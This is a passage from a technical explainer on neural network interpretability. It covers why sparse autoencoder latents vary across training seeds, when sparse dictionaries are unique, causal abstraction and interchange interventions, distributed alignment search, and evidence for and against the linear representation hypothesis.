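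An unstable latent rarely reappears under another seed, but the unstable latents from different seeds occupy much the same part of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues fitted subspaces to the unstable directions from one seed and found that they fitted those from other seeds almost as well. Some overlap is expected by chance because the subspaces are large. Their effective dimension is 59% to 65% of the layer's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable latents. A random subspace of 480 dimensions would capture about 62% of the squared length of a typical vector.

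A synthetic example shows how a subspace can be recoverable even when its axes are not. Gerasimov and colleagues generated data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each data point was the sum of eight randomly chosen features. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 features almost perfectly, but the latents for the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs.

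When two of the 20 features are active, the data contain only their sum, and many other pairs of directions in the plane could produce the same point. The SAE needs latents that span the plane, and the seed influences which ones it learns. The researchers partly recovered the original directions by clustering the cases in which only one unstable latent was active. They acknowledge that the example shows that shared subspaces can cause instability, not that they cause all of it in real models.

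Sometimes there may be no correct axes to recover. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B represents concepts such as days, temperatures and colours along curves and curved surfaces. The days of the week form a loop, and moving the activations gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" changed the model's output gradually too. An SAE can describe a loop with a few latents that span its plane, or with many latents that each cover a short arc. SAEs trained with different seeds can divide the loop in different places, with no division better than another. In practice, SAEs tended to produce an untidy mixture of the two.

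### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Long before SAEs, mathematicians studied when sparse descriptions are unique. A central quantity is the spark of a dictionary, the smallest number of its vectors that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them is zero with at least one non-zero weight. Suppose two codes z and z′ each have at most k active latents and produce the same activations, so that Wz = Wz′, where W is the dictionary. Then W(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k non-zero entries. If the spark is greater than 2k, z and z′ must therefore be equal.

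Any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent, so the pentagon of five features in two dimensions has a spark of 3. This guarantees a unique code when one feature is active but not when two are. The plane in the synthetic example also reduces the spark to 3, whereas guaranteeing a unique code with eight active features would require a spark above 16. Computing the spark is NP-hard (*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency*, 2025), so there is no practical way to check it for a large dictionary.

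The discussion so far has assumed a given dictionary, but an SAE has to learn one. Song and colleagues rely on a theorem that the dictionary is also unique, apart from the order and scale of its entries, if the spark condition holds, the codes are exactly k-sparse, reconstruction is perfect and the data sample is suitable. A sample of k × C(m, k)² codes is enough, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents out of m. For 16 latents with three active, that is 940,800 codes. For 16,384 latents with 64 active, the number has more than 360 digits.

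Far less data can be enough in practice. With 16 latents for 16 true features, TopK SAEs trained on 50,000 points recovered the true directions with an average similarity of 0.97. But this depended on having the right number of latents, which nobody knows for a real network. When Song and colleagues used 160 latents for 80 features, the SAEs still matched the true features well, at 0.95, but matched each other at only 0.77 because the spare latents differed from one SAE to another.

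*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves a result under conditions closer to practice. If two SAEs have small reconstruction error, their latents occur in varied combinations, and the latents within each combination that occurs are nearly perpendicular, then the SAEs must have nearly the same dictionary and codes. The difference shrinks to zero as the error does.

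They also proved that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes. For example, in a dictionary with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), the point (1, 1) is both the sum of the first two and about 0.71 times the sum of the last two. Two TopK SAEs could have exactly these latents and still activate different ones for the same point.

Nelson and colleagues redesigned the SAE to bring it closer to their conditions. On synthetic data, the average similarity between the dictionaries of two runs rose from 0.61 to 0.999. On Pythia-160M, the same design reconstructed the activations better than an ordinary TopK SAE, but its similarity was 0.80, compared with 0.81 for the TopK SAE. A simpler change, allowing latents to take negative values, reached 0.87. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports that computing a better sparse code for each data point before every update makes dictionaries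 more consistent on several vision and language models. The method evidently causes some of the instability, but no method has yet removed it from a real language model.

Better optimisation cannot always recover the true features either. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two features point in opposite directions and are active at strengths 1.0 and 0.8. The activations contain only the difference, so the SAE finds the first feature at 0.2 and misses the second. In their analysis, SAEs are guaranteed to recover the true features only when features are so rare that two are almost never active together.

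### Whether there is a list to find

Synthetic tests begin with a list of true features, and Smith doubts that real networks have one. One reason is that it is hard to define which concepts are simple. "Dog" could be one concept or a compound of breeds, and it is unclear whether "greyhound" is simpler or more complex. Another is that a variable, such as a loop counter in a program, can have a clear role in a computation without corresponding to anything in the input. Looking at the inputs that activate such a variable would not reveal what it does.

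Drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Smith argues more radically that a system can know something without representing it explicitly. The chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because of a search through many possible continuations. It represents the chosen move, but the reasons for the choice may be spread over the whole search. Similarly, a network could follow a rule through many small circuits without having a direction that represents the rule.

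These arguments challenge different parts of the strong claim. If concepts have no natural smallest units, people may be unable to interpret every entry on the list of features, but the list could still be unique. If some knowledge is only implicit, even a unique list would be incomplete. Neither argument shows that SAEs must find different directions on different runs, so the case against uniqueness rests mainly on the experiments. In a comment under the essay, Smith wrote that the strong claim seems to predict convergence in a wide enough or well-tuned SAE, and that he knew of no evidence for this even in toy models. There is now some evidence from toy models, but their data are built from a fixed list of features.

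Smith suggests that SAEs may still be useful. One direction may be enough to show that a model represents something dangerous, although showing that it represents nothing dangerous would require a complete list of its features. Paulo and Belrose likewise regard an SAE as a useful way to divide up activation space, and Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size to suit the task. Song and colleagues reply that even a practical tool should give repeatable results, because otherwise researchers have to interpret the latents again after every run.

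Researchers can get more repeatable latents without assuming that they are the true ones. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept those that recurred most often, and briefly trained the resulting SAE. It explained about as much variance as an ordinary SAE, and did slightly better on two of four benchmark measures and slightly worse on the other two.

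## Causal abstraction: when a network implements an algorithm

A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary from activations alone, so its training doesn't depend on how the rest of the network uses them. Causal abstraction instead starts from an algorithm and sets conditions under which parts of a network behave like the algorithm's variables, both when the network runs normally and when someone changes those parts.

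### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule, called its mechanism, that computes its value from other variables. The "both relations" algorithm for hierarchical equality is a causal model. If each of the items w, x, y and z is either 0 or 1, its rules are:

- E₁ is 1 if w = x, and 0 otherwise.
- E₂ is 1 if y = z, and 0 otherwise.
- The answer is 1 (True) if E₁ = E₂, and 0 (False) otherwise.

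On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), for example, E₁ is 1, E₂ is 0 and the answer is 0. A hard intervention replaces one or more rules with constants. If we set E₂ to 1 on this input, y and z keep their values, because they do not depend on E₂. The answer still follows its own rule, so it changes to 1.

A neural network is a causal model too. Its variables are the inputs, neurons and outputs, and its mechanisms are the weighted sums and non-linear functions that connect them. An interchange intervention is a hard intervention that fixes variables to the values they took when the network ran on another input.

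### Exact transformations

The theory predates its use on neural networks. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) asked when two causal models with different amounts of detail describe the same system. In one of their examples, some experiments found that raising total cholesterol increased heart disease, and others found a reduction. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which harms the heart, and HDL, which protects it. A diet that raises LDL can have the same effect on the total as one that raises HDL, but the opposite effect on the heart, so a causal model that contains only the total cannot predict the results of both diets.

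To compare a detailed model L with a simpler model H, we need two maps. The map τ turns a complete state of L into a state of H, and ω turns interventions on L into interventions on H. H is an exact transformation of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i)),

where Run gives the final values of all the variables. On the left, we intervene on the detailed model, let it run, and simplify the result. On the right, we simplify the intervention and run the simple model. Every permitted intervention on H must also have at least one counterpart in L, and if one intervention on L includes another, the same must hold for their counterparts in H.

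Rubenstein and colleagues compared probability distributions over states. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues use the version without probabilities because a trained network usually gives the same activations for the same input.

*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) showed that the definition is too permissive. Suppose X₁ determines X₂ in one model, but neither variable affects the other in a second model. Suppose also that the only permitted intervention on the first model sets X₁, and the only one on the second sets both variables to the same value. Setting X₁ to 1 in the first model produces the state (1, 1), and so does setting both variables to 1 in the second. Each model is therefore an exact transformation of the other, even though X₁ affects X₂ in only one of them.

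This happens because the definition lets us choose ω freely, so we can pair an intervention on one variable with an intervention on two. Beckers and Halpern instead derive ω from τ. An intervention on L then corresponds to an intervention on H only if τ maps the states of L that remain possible after the intervention on L onto exactly the states of H that remain possible after the intervention on H.

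### Grouping variables into cells

The strictest definition in Beckers and Halpern's paper is constructive abstraction. It divides the variables of L into separate cells, one for each variable of H, and a group of leftover variables that we ignore. Each cell has a map that turns the values of its variables into a value of the corresponding variable of H. Together these maps determine τ and ω, so only interventions that set whole cells count.

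Beckers and Halpern give the example of an election with 99 voters in three groups of 33, where the members of a group respond the same way to a campaign's advertisements. The simpler model replaces the individual votes with three totals. Setting all 33 votes in a group fixes its total, but setting a single vote only narrows the range of possible totals, so it does not correspond to any intervention on the simpler model.

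Some useful simplifications do not fit this pattern. Beckers and Halpern describe an object with velocity v, height h and mass m, and a simpler model with two variables, the kinetic energy ½mv² and the potential energy 9.81mh. The mass contributes to both energies, so it cannot belong to only one cell. The simpler model still works if we always set v, h and m together. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out that the same problem usually arises in neural networks, because features are spread over overlapping sets of neurons.

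Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, under some technical conditions, an abstraction that supports every intervention on the simpler model must have separate cells. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of such abstractions without separate cells.

### A network built by hand

Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote down the weights of a small network that has the "both relations" algorithm as a constructive abstraction. It has four inputs, two layers of four hidden neurons, and one output. The first hidden layer computes

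h₁ = ReLU(w − x), h₂ = ReLU(x − w), h₃ = ReLU(y − z), h₄ = ReLU(z − y).

The second computes

k₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), k₂ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂), k₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂), k₄ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄),

and the last step is

output = ReLU(k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄).

The sum a = h₁ + h₂ is 0 if w and x are equal and 1 if they differ, and b is the corresponding sum for y and z. Then k₁ + k₂ = |a − b|, and the output is ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b)). If both pairs are equal, the output is 0. If both are unequal, the value inside the ReLU is −1.98, so the output is also 0. If only one pair is equal, the output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01.

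With binary inputs, k₁ + k₂ is enough to solve the task. The other two neurons are useful in the longer version by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, where two real numbers encode each shape. The code for a pentagon differs from that for a square by 1.58 in total, and from that for a triangle by 1.30. An input with one pentagon-square pair and one pentagon-triangle pair should count as True because both pairs are unequal, but |a − b| is 0.28 instead of 0. Subtracting nearly all of a + b makes the value negative, so the ReLU turns it into 0.

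We match the algorithm to the network by assigning h₁ and h₂ to E₁, h₃ and h₄ to E₂, and the output neuron to the answer. We ignore the second hidden layer. The map for E₁ gives 1 if h₁ = h₂ and 0 otherwise, and the map for E₂ does the same with h₃ and h₄. The map for the answer gives 1 if the output is 0 or less.

In this example, the base is (1, 1, 0, 1) and the source is (0, 1, 0, 0). In the algorithm, we replace the base's value of E₁ with the source's. In the network, we do the same with h₁ and h₂.

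| Run | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Output | E₁, E₂ | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Source | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Base after the swap | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 1 |

The answer is False for both inputs, but after the swap it is True in both models. The models agree for every base and source because the later layers use h₁ and h₂ only through their sum, which is 0 for an equal pair and 1 for an unequal one. For the longer network, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues used code to check this agreement. With 81 possible inputs, there are 81³ = 531,441 ways to choose a base, a source for E₁ and a source for E₂.

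The map for E₁ has to stay undefined for values the network never produces. On any input, (h₁, h₂) is (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1). If we force it to (1, 1), the two neurons are equal, so the map would give E₁ = 1. But their sum is 2, and the network computes its output as if the pair were unequal. When y = z, for example, the output is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, which means False, whereas the algorithm's answer is True. Beckers and Halpern require each cell's map to cover all possible values. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues allow partial maps, so their version does not cover states the network never reaches.

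The method for interchange interventions also determines the maps for the intermediate variables once we have chosen the cells and matched the inputs. For each input, the map must send the cell's value to the value of the algorithm's variable on that input. Such a map may not exist. For example, the neuron h₁ is 0 when w and x are equal, but also when w = 0 and x = 1, so no map from h₁ alone can give E₁.

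We can also turn the network into the algorithm one step at a time. First we remove the second hidden layer, connecting the first directly to the output. Then we merge h₁ and h₂ into one variable whose values are pairs of numbers, and do the same with h₃ and h₄. Finally we merge values, so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) both become "unequal". Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues proved that every match between cells and variables breaks down into removing variables, merging variables and merging values.

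Constructive abstraction requires the algorithm and the network to agree after each intervention, but it does not require each rule in the algorithm to have a counterpart in the network. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, define a stricter version that does. In the network above, the rule for E₁ would correspond to the weights leading into h₁ and h₂, and the rule for the answer would correspond to the two layers after them. They leave open how often this stricter relation holds in typical cases, and they note that researchers have not agreed which of the many related definitions suits which situation.

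### Approximate abstraction

An algorithm can describe a system well without matching it exactly. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) discusses a detailed climate model whose variables are wind speeds and sea surface temperatures across the equatorial Pacific. A simpler model has one variable for wind and one for temperature, and one value of the temperature variable corresponds to El Niño. The simpler model's predictions are informative but only roughly right.

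There are several ways to measure the error. Suppose a system adds two whole numbers and we only care about the last digit of the sum. A simpler model adds the last digits of the two numbers without carrying, so for 7 and 8 it gives 15 instead of 5. It is wrong by 10 for the 45 of the 100 digit pairs that add up to 10 or more, so its worst error is 10, its average error is 4.5, and it is right for 55% of pairs. Beckers and colleagues use the worst error over all interventions. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues leave open how to compare states, how probable each intervention is, and how to combine the results.

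One such measure is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. For the hand-built network with the cells described above, IIA is 100%. Suppose instead that we assign only h₁ to E₁ and ignore h₂. If we choose the base and source at random from the 16 binary inputs and swap h₁, IIA is 11/16, or about 69%. The swap always works when the source has w = 1 and x = 0, but when the source has w = 0 and x = 1, it works only if the base has those values too.

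This score is less impressive than it looks, because swapping a neuron with no outgoing connections would score 50%. The base and source have the same value of E₁ half the time, and when they do, the algorithm also predicts no change. The score also depends on the choice of inputs. If w = 0 and x = 1 never occur together, h₂ is always 0, and h₁ alone scores 100%.

### Translating a network into new variables

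The hand-built network has a separate group of neurons for each of the algorithm's variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard note that earlier work did not find such groups in a network trained on the same task. But the algorithm did fit the trained network after the researchers rotated a hidden layer, using a rotation they found by gradient descent.

Rotating a layer is an example of a translation, a reversible recoding of the complete state of a causal model. To find the mechanisms of the new variables, we convert their values into the old ones, apply the old mechanisms, and convert the results back. If F stands for the old mechanisms, τ for the translation and v for a state in the new variables, the new mechanisms are

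F\*(v) = τ(F(τ⁻¹(v))).

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues give the example of a variable that holds a three-digit number, with each digit treated as a variable of its own. Setting the tens digit to 9 changes 472 to 492 and 385 to 395. This is a hard intervention on the digit but not on the original variable, because it does not set that variable to a constant. Instead, the original variable's new mechanism depends on its old one. The researchers call any operation that turns old mechanisms into new ones an interventional.

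Setting a variable twice leaves it at the second value, and setting two different variables gives the same result in either order. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that these two properties capture how hard interventions combine, and they call a set of operations that combine in this way an intervention algebra. Not every interventional amounts to setting a hidden variable. For example, one that flips a variable between 0 and 1 lacks the first property, because applying it twice restores the original value. Setting digits has both properties, as does setting the variables produced by any translation. The paper defines modular features as any variables that a translation makes available for such interventions. This definition includes neurons and perpendicular directions, but features need not be linear.

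Geiger, Harding and Icard propose a definition of what it means for a system to implement an algorithm, which combines translation with grouping. We first choose a class of permitted translations, such as all rotations or all one-to-one maps. An algorithm is an abstraction under translation of a network, relative to that class, if some translation in the class turns the network into a model that has the algorithm as a constructive abstraction. If the only permitted translation leaves everything unchanged, the definition reduces to constructive abstraction. Permitting more translations can increase the number of algorithms that a network implements, but cannot reduce it.

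### A circuit that stores its answer

The effect of translation is easier to see in M\*, a second circuit by Geiger, Harding and Icard, which is the "relation and answer" algorithm. The variable D₁ is 1 if w = x and 0 otherwise, D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D₂.

Without translation, M\* does not implement "both relations". E₂ needs its own cell, but neither D₁ nor D₂ alone determines whether y = z. But the two algorithms carry the same information, so a translation can solve the problem:

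E₁ = D₁, and E₂ = 1 if D₁ = D₂ and 0 otherwise.

In the other direction, D₁ = E₁, and D₂ is 1 if E₁ = E₂ and 0 otherwise. The translated circuit has the same rules as the "both relations" algorithm.

Now suppose we set E₁ to 0. In "both relations", the answer becomes 1 if y and z differ, and 0 if they are equal. To get the same result in M\*, we have to replace two mechanisms. D₁ becomes the constant 0, and D₂, which used to depend on all four inputs, becomes 1 if y ≠ z and 0 otherwise. On the input (1, 1, 0, 0), this changes the answer from 1 to 0 in both models. Replacing only the mechanism of D₁ would not change the answer.

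The new mechanism for D₂ depends on earlier interventions. If we have already fixed E₂ at 1, setting E₁ to 0 must turn D₂ into the constant 0. Otherwise the result would depend on which variable we set first.

The variables we read a feature from can therefore differ from the ones we have to change to set it. We can read E₁ from D₁ alone, but to set it we have to change the mechanisms of both D₁ and D₂. We need both variables to read E₂, but to set it to 1 we only have to change the mechanism of D₂, so that D₂ equals 1 when w = x and 0 otherwise.

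Whether M\* implements "both relations" depends on the class of translations allowed. Written as arithmetic, the translation gives E₂ = 1 − D₁ − D₂ + 2D₁D₂. The product D₁D₂ makes the translation nonlinear, so it is not in a class that contains only linear maps.

### Features as nodes in an algorithm

Causal abstraction suggests defining a feature as a variable, or node, in an algorithm, together with the cell that realises it and the map that relates their values. If the match requires a translation, the definition includes that too. In the hand-built network, the feature "w = x" consists of the node E₁, the neurons h₁ and h₂, and the map that sends (0, 0) to 1 and both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to 0.

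A feature in this sense requires that the inputs give the cell the right value and that changing this value have the right effect on later computation. A probe tests only the first requirement. Testing only the second is also not enough, because changing the activations along some direction may alter the output even if the network never uses that direction to track anything in the input.

Features also exist only relative to an algorithm. The hand-built network has other exact abstractions besides "both relations". One goes straight from the four inputs to the answer and ignores all the hidden neurons. Relative to that algorithm, the network has no internal features. Another has separate nodes for "w is greater than x" and "x is greater than w", and two more for y and z. Each node corresponds to one neuron, so h₁ is a whole feature, whereas in "both relations" it is only half of one. These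 descriptions do not contradict each other, because E₁ merges two of the more detailed nodes.

Cases where we want to say that a network has made a mistake are harder. Geiger, Harding and Icard adopt three conditions for representation from earlier work by Harding: a state must carry information about a property, the system must use that information, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property. Suppose a network follows "both relations" except that it treats one particular pair of different shapes as equal. Relative to "both relations", it misrepresents that pair, which explains its wrong answers. But a second algorithm, whose rule for E₂ includes this exception, matches the network perfectly, and relative to that algorithm there is no misrepresentation, because E₂ has the value it should have.

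We can therefore call the network's state a mistake only if we prefer the less accurate algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that we might prefer it because it leaves out the exception and so is simpler, and simpler algorithms may be better at predicting what a system will do. If the larger system tends to correct such answers, the simpler algorithm may also describe what the network is moving towards.

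## How the choice of alignment map decides what counts as a feature

The circuit M\* implements "both relations" only if we allow non-linear maps. In a trained network, too, the class of maps decides which variables an experimenter can find, as a layer with two neurons shows. Suppose a network keeps track of two variables, u and v, and stores them as

a = (u + v)/√2 and b = (u − v)/√2.

Later layers can recover u as (a + b)/√2 and v as (a − b)/√2. To test whether u is a feature of this layer, we take a base input with u = 1 and v = 0 and a source input with u = 0 and v = 1. If some part of the layer holds only u, copying that part from the source run into the base run should set u to 0 and leave v at 0.

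| What we swap | a, b afterwards | u, v afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.71, 0.71 | 1, 0 |
| Neuron a | 0.71, 0.71 | 1, 0 |
| Neuron b | 0.71, −0.71 | 0, 1 |
| The value of (a + b)/√2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Neuron a has the same value on both inputs, so swapping it does nothing. Swapping b changes both u and v. Only the swap along the rotated axis changes u alone. So u is a feature of this layer if we allow rotations, but not if the alignment map has to be the identity. Under the identity map, the layer's features are instead the sum and the difference of u and v.

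### Four classes of map

A rotation keeps the axes perpendicular, so it can separate two variables only if the network stores them along perpendicular directions. Suppose instead that a = u + 0.6v and b = 0.8v. Changing u moves the activations along (1, 0), and changing v moves them along (0.6, 0.8), 53 degrees away. With the same base and source, a swap along (1, 0) leaves v unchanged but sets u to 0.6. A swap along (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to v's direction, sets u to 0 but changes v to 0.6. No single direction sets u to 0 and leaves v unchanged. A linear map that need not preserve angles can use the coordinates a − 0.75b and 1.25b, which equal u and v, so swapping the first coordinate changes only u.

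Linear maps also fail to separate u and v if a = u and b = v + u², where u can be 0, 1 or 2. The coordinates a and b − a² separate them, but v is not a weighted sum of a and b. If u were always 0 or 1, u² would equal u, and a linear map would be enough. The class of map needed therefore depends on the inputs as well as the network.

| Class of map | New coordinates | Assumption about encoding |
|---|---|---|
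| Identity | The neurons themselves | Each variable has its own neurons |
| Rotation | Weighted sums along perpendicular axes | Variables occupy perpendicular subspaces |
| Invertible linear | Any reversible set of weighted sums | Variables occupy separate subspaces, at any angle |
| Invertible non-linear | Any reversible functions of the activations | The layer keeps the variables in some recoverable form |

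Each class includes the ones above it, so the best possible IIA cannot fall down the table. Sutter and colleagues match rotations to the linear representation hypothesis, but rotations also assume that feature directions are perpendicular. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) treats this as an additional property and notes that real directions are rarely exactly perpendicular.

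### Distributed alignment search

We knew the right rotation for the two-neuron layer because we had written down the encoding. For a trained network, Geiger, Wu and colleagues find it with gradient descent, in a method they call distributed alignment search (DAS). To look for one variable of an algorithm, it goes through these steps:

1. Choose the algorithm, the variable, a layer of the network, and the number k of dimensions that the variable may occupy.
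2. Start with a random rotation R of that layer's activation space.
3. Run the network on a base and a source. Rotate both sets of activations, replace the base's first k coordinates with the source's, rotate back, and let the network finish.
4. Swap the variable in the algorithm for the same base and source, and take the algorithm's output as the target.
5. Adjust R to bring the network's output closer to the target, keeping the network's own weights fixed. Repeat with many pairs of inputs.
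6. Fix R and measure IIA on pairs that played no part in the training.

If h_b and h_s are the base's and source's activations, the third step replaces h_b with

h′ = R⁻¹[P R h_s + (I − P) R h_b],

where P keeps the first k coordinates and sets the rest to zero. If the algorithm has two variables, each gets its own block of coordinates, and an experiment can take their values from two different sources.

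The training uses only the network's outputs. Unlike the training of a probe, it doesn't compare the first k coordinates with the value of the variable, so it doesn't favor a direction that tracks the variable perfectly but has no effect on later layers. However, a rotation of a 768-dimensional space has 294,528 adjustable angles, and this freedom is why the last step needs new pairs.

### Hierarchical equality with and without rotations

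Geiger, Wu and colleagues first applied DAS to three-layer networks that had learned the hierarchical equality task. Each item was a random vector, and the networks also answered correctly for vectors they had never seen. The table shows the best IIA in the first layer for three of the candidate algorithms.

| Method | Both relations | Left relation | First item |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
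| Neuron-aligned map closest to the learned rotation | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Search over groups of neurons | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

Guessing would score about 0.5. With a rotation, the "both relations" algorithm describes the network perfectly, whereas no neuron-aligned map that the researchers tried came close. Their search considered only windows of neighbouring neurons, and for "both relations" the neuron-aligned map closest to the learned rotation scored higher than any map the search found. But when Sutter and colleagues later added neurons one at a time, choosing whichever helped most, the identity map still generally did worst.

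The score of 1.00 came from giving each of the two relations eight dimensions, which used up the whole 16-neuron layer. With two dimensions each, the score was 0.97, and with one each it was 0.88. Each score is the best of three runs, measured on the pairs that DAS trained on. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment with held-out pairs and found the same pattern.

In both studies, the relations became harder to find in deeper layers. In the original experiment, the best DAS score for "both relations" fell from 0.67 in the second layer to 0.53 in the third. But when Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation with an invertible neural network, IIA was close to perfect in all three layers, so the lower DAS score doesn't establish that the network has merged the two relations into an answer by the third layer. Whether that layer has a feature for "w = x" thus depends on the class of maps,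 although maps this flexible can also score above 80% on networks with random weights.

A subspace that scores well can also contain finer structure. Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a second rotation inside the subspace for "w = x" to see whether it just stored the two items. The second rotation scored 0.51, so the network seems to represent the relation itself. They then ran the same check on BERT, an early language model, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. The sentences differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car", and a negation in both reversed the answer. DAS found one subspace for negation and another for whether the first word implies the second, with an IIA of 1.00. But the second subspace split almost perfectly, at 0.98, into one part for each word, so it stored the two words, from which later layers could compute the relation, and not the relation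 itself.

### Rotations in larger language models

The advantage of rotations carries over to larger pretrained models. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, compares DAS with two methods that choose from a ready-made list, either the native coordinates of the residual stream or the latents of an SAE. These are the average IIAs across layers for Llama 3.1 8B, in per cent:

| Variable | DAS | Native coordinates | SAE latents | Whole vector |
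|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city | 75 | 68 | 64 | 53 |
| Country of a city | 58 | 53 | 50 | 47 |
| Language of a city | 63 | 58 | 55 | 47 |
| Position of the correct answer in a list | 77 | 66 | 58 | 46 |
| Carried digit in an addition | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |

DAS builds its directions for the variable in question, so one would expect it to perform best. Selected native coordinates also do better than selected SAE latents, which is more surprising. This fits the weak preference for native axes that de Varda and colleagues found, but the rotated subspaces do better still.

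The carried digit is the hardest variable to locate. In 17 + 25, the ones digits add up to 12, so the algorithm carries a 1. In 30 + 47, it carries nothing. Replacing the first sum's carried digit with the second's should change the answer from 42 to 32. This worked only some of the time in Llama and no better than chance in Gemma 2. *MIB* suggests that the models may not use such a variable, or may encode it non-linearly.

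### Variables that researchers have found with linear maps

Geiger, Harding and Icard list studies that use linear maps to locate variables in tasks including arithmetic, sentiment analysis, factual recall, game playing, judging truth, and syntax. In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) extended this to a continuous variable, how strongly a verb favours one sentence structure over another. They found a direction for this preference in vectors taken from language models, and moving the vectors along it shifted which structure the models preferred.

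The list is long partly because researchers use linear tools. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) notes that principal component analysis, SAEs and DAS with rotations all compute a feature's value by projecting activations onto a line. A search with these tools cannot return a non-linear variable. Geiger, Harding and Icard make the same point about the studies they list, which all assume that a linear map will reveal the variable if it is there.

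A search may also fail because the experimenter looked for the wrong variable. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) discusses a small GPT model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62% to 75% of the time, which suggested a non-linear encoding. Nanda and colleagues then trained probes to tell the current player's pieces from the opponent's, and accuracy reached 99% in the fourth layer.

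Suppose we write +1 for the current player's piece and −1 for the opponent's, and +1 for Black's turn and −1 for White's. The product of the two is +1 for a black piece and −1 for a white one. A layer can store both values along directions in its activation space, but a linear probe computes only weighted sums, not products, so a probe for colour will fail on data that includes both players' turns. The encoding is linear when we describe pieces as the current player's or the opponent's but not when we describe them as black or white, although the two descriptions contain the same information once we know whose turn it is.

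Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a particular model, layer, definition of the feature and set of inputs. One counterexample is enough to refute the strong hypothesis, that all features are linear. The weak hypothesis, that some features are linear, is so hard to refute that they doubt it should be called a hypothesis. They also describe a causal version from Park and colleagues, which makes three predictions about pairs of words such as "king" and "queen": the differences between the paired words lie in one shared subspace, a linear probe can measure the concept on which the words differ, and adding a vector can change that concept.

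*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes whether a layer stores features linearly from whether later layers can read them linearly. It shows that both are possible in superposition, even with exponentially more features than neurons.

### Why training produces linear representations

Earlier theory explained linear representations only in a language model's last activation vector. The model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of this vector and a vector for that token, and the proofs rely on this linear step. Lee and colleagues point out that the proofs therefore don't apply to earlier layers, where most researchers look for features.

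*How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) studies how linearity develops during training. Its simplest case has two binary concepts, shape and colour. The paper takes the direction from circles to squares among red objects and the same direction among blue objects, and uses the cosine of the angle between the two as a score. A score of 1 means that shape has the same direction for both colours.

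The score depends on how the data combine the two concepts. One component of the data depends on shape alone, and another on the particular combination, distinguishing red squares and blue circles from blue squares and red circles. Let ν be the strength of the second component relative to the first, with νₓ for the inputs and νᵧ for the targets. A linear network with one hidden layer ends its training with the score

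(1 − √(νₓνᵧ)) / (1 + √(νₓνᵧ)).

For example, if νₓ is 0.25 and νᵧ is 0.04, the square root of their product is 0.1 and the final score is 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82. The raw inputs alone would score 0.6. If the targets are just the shape and the colour, νᵧ is 0 and the final score is 1.

Yang and colleagues also show that depth raises the score and non-linearities such as the ReLU lower it. In the image model DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4, linear probes generalised better when the researchers removed non-linearities. The exact formula relies on strong assumptions, including that the final layer is always at its optimum. But the theory explains why linear representations are common but not universal, and why they are rarely perfectly linear. When the researchers trained a deep image network on pictures of simple 3D shapes, its score rose and fell, then settled well below 1.

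Language models show a similar dependence on data. Lee and colleagues report that Merullo and colleagues found linear representations in GPT-J and OLMo 7B for relations whose members often appear together in text, such as countries and their capitals, but not for rarer ones, such as companies and their chief executives.

### Storing position as magnitude

The clearest counterexample to the strong hypothesis comes from small recurrent networks. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs, a type of recurrent network, to read up to nine random tokens and then repeat them. A GRU reads one token at a time and keeps its memory in a single vector, so the vector must record which token came at which position.

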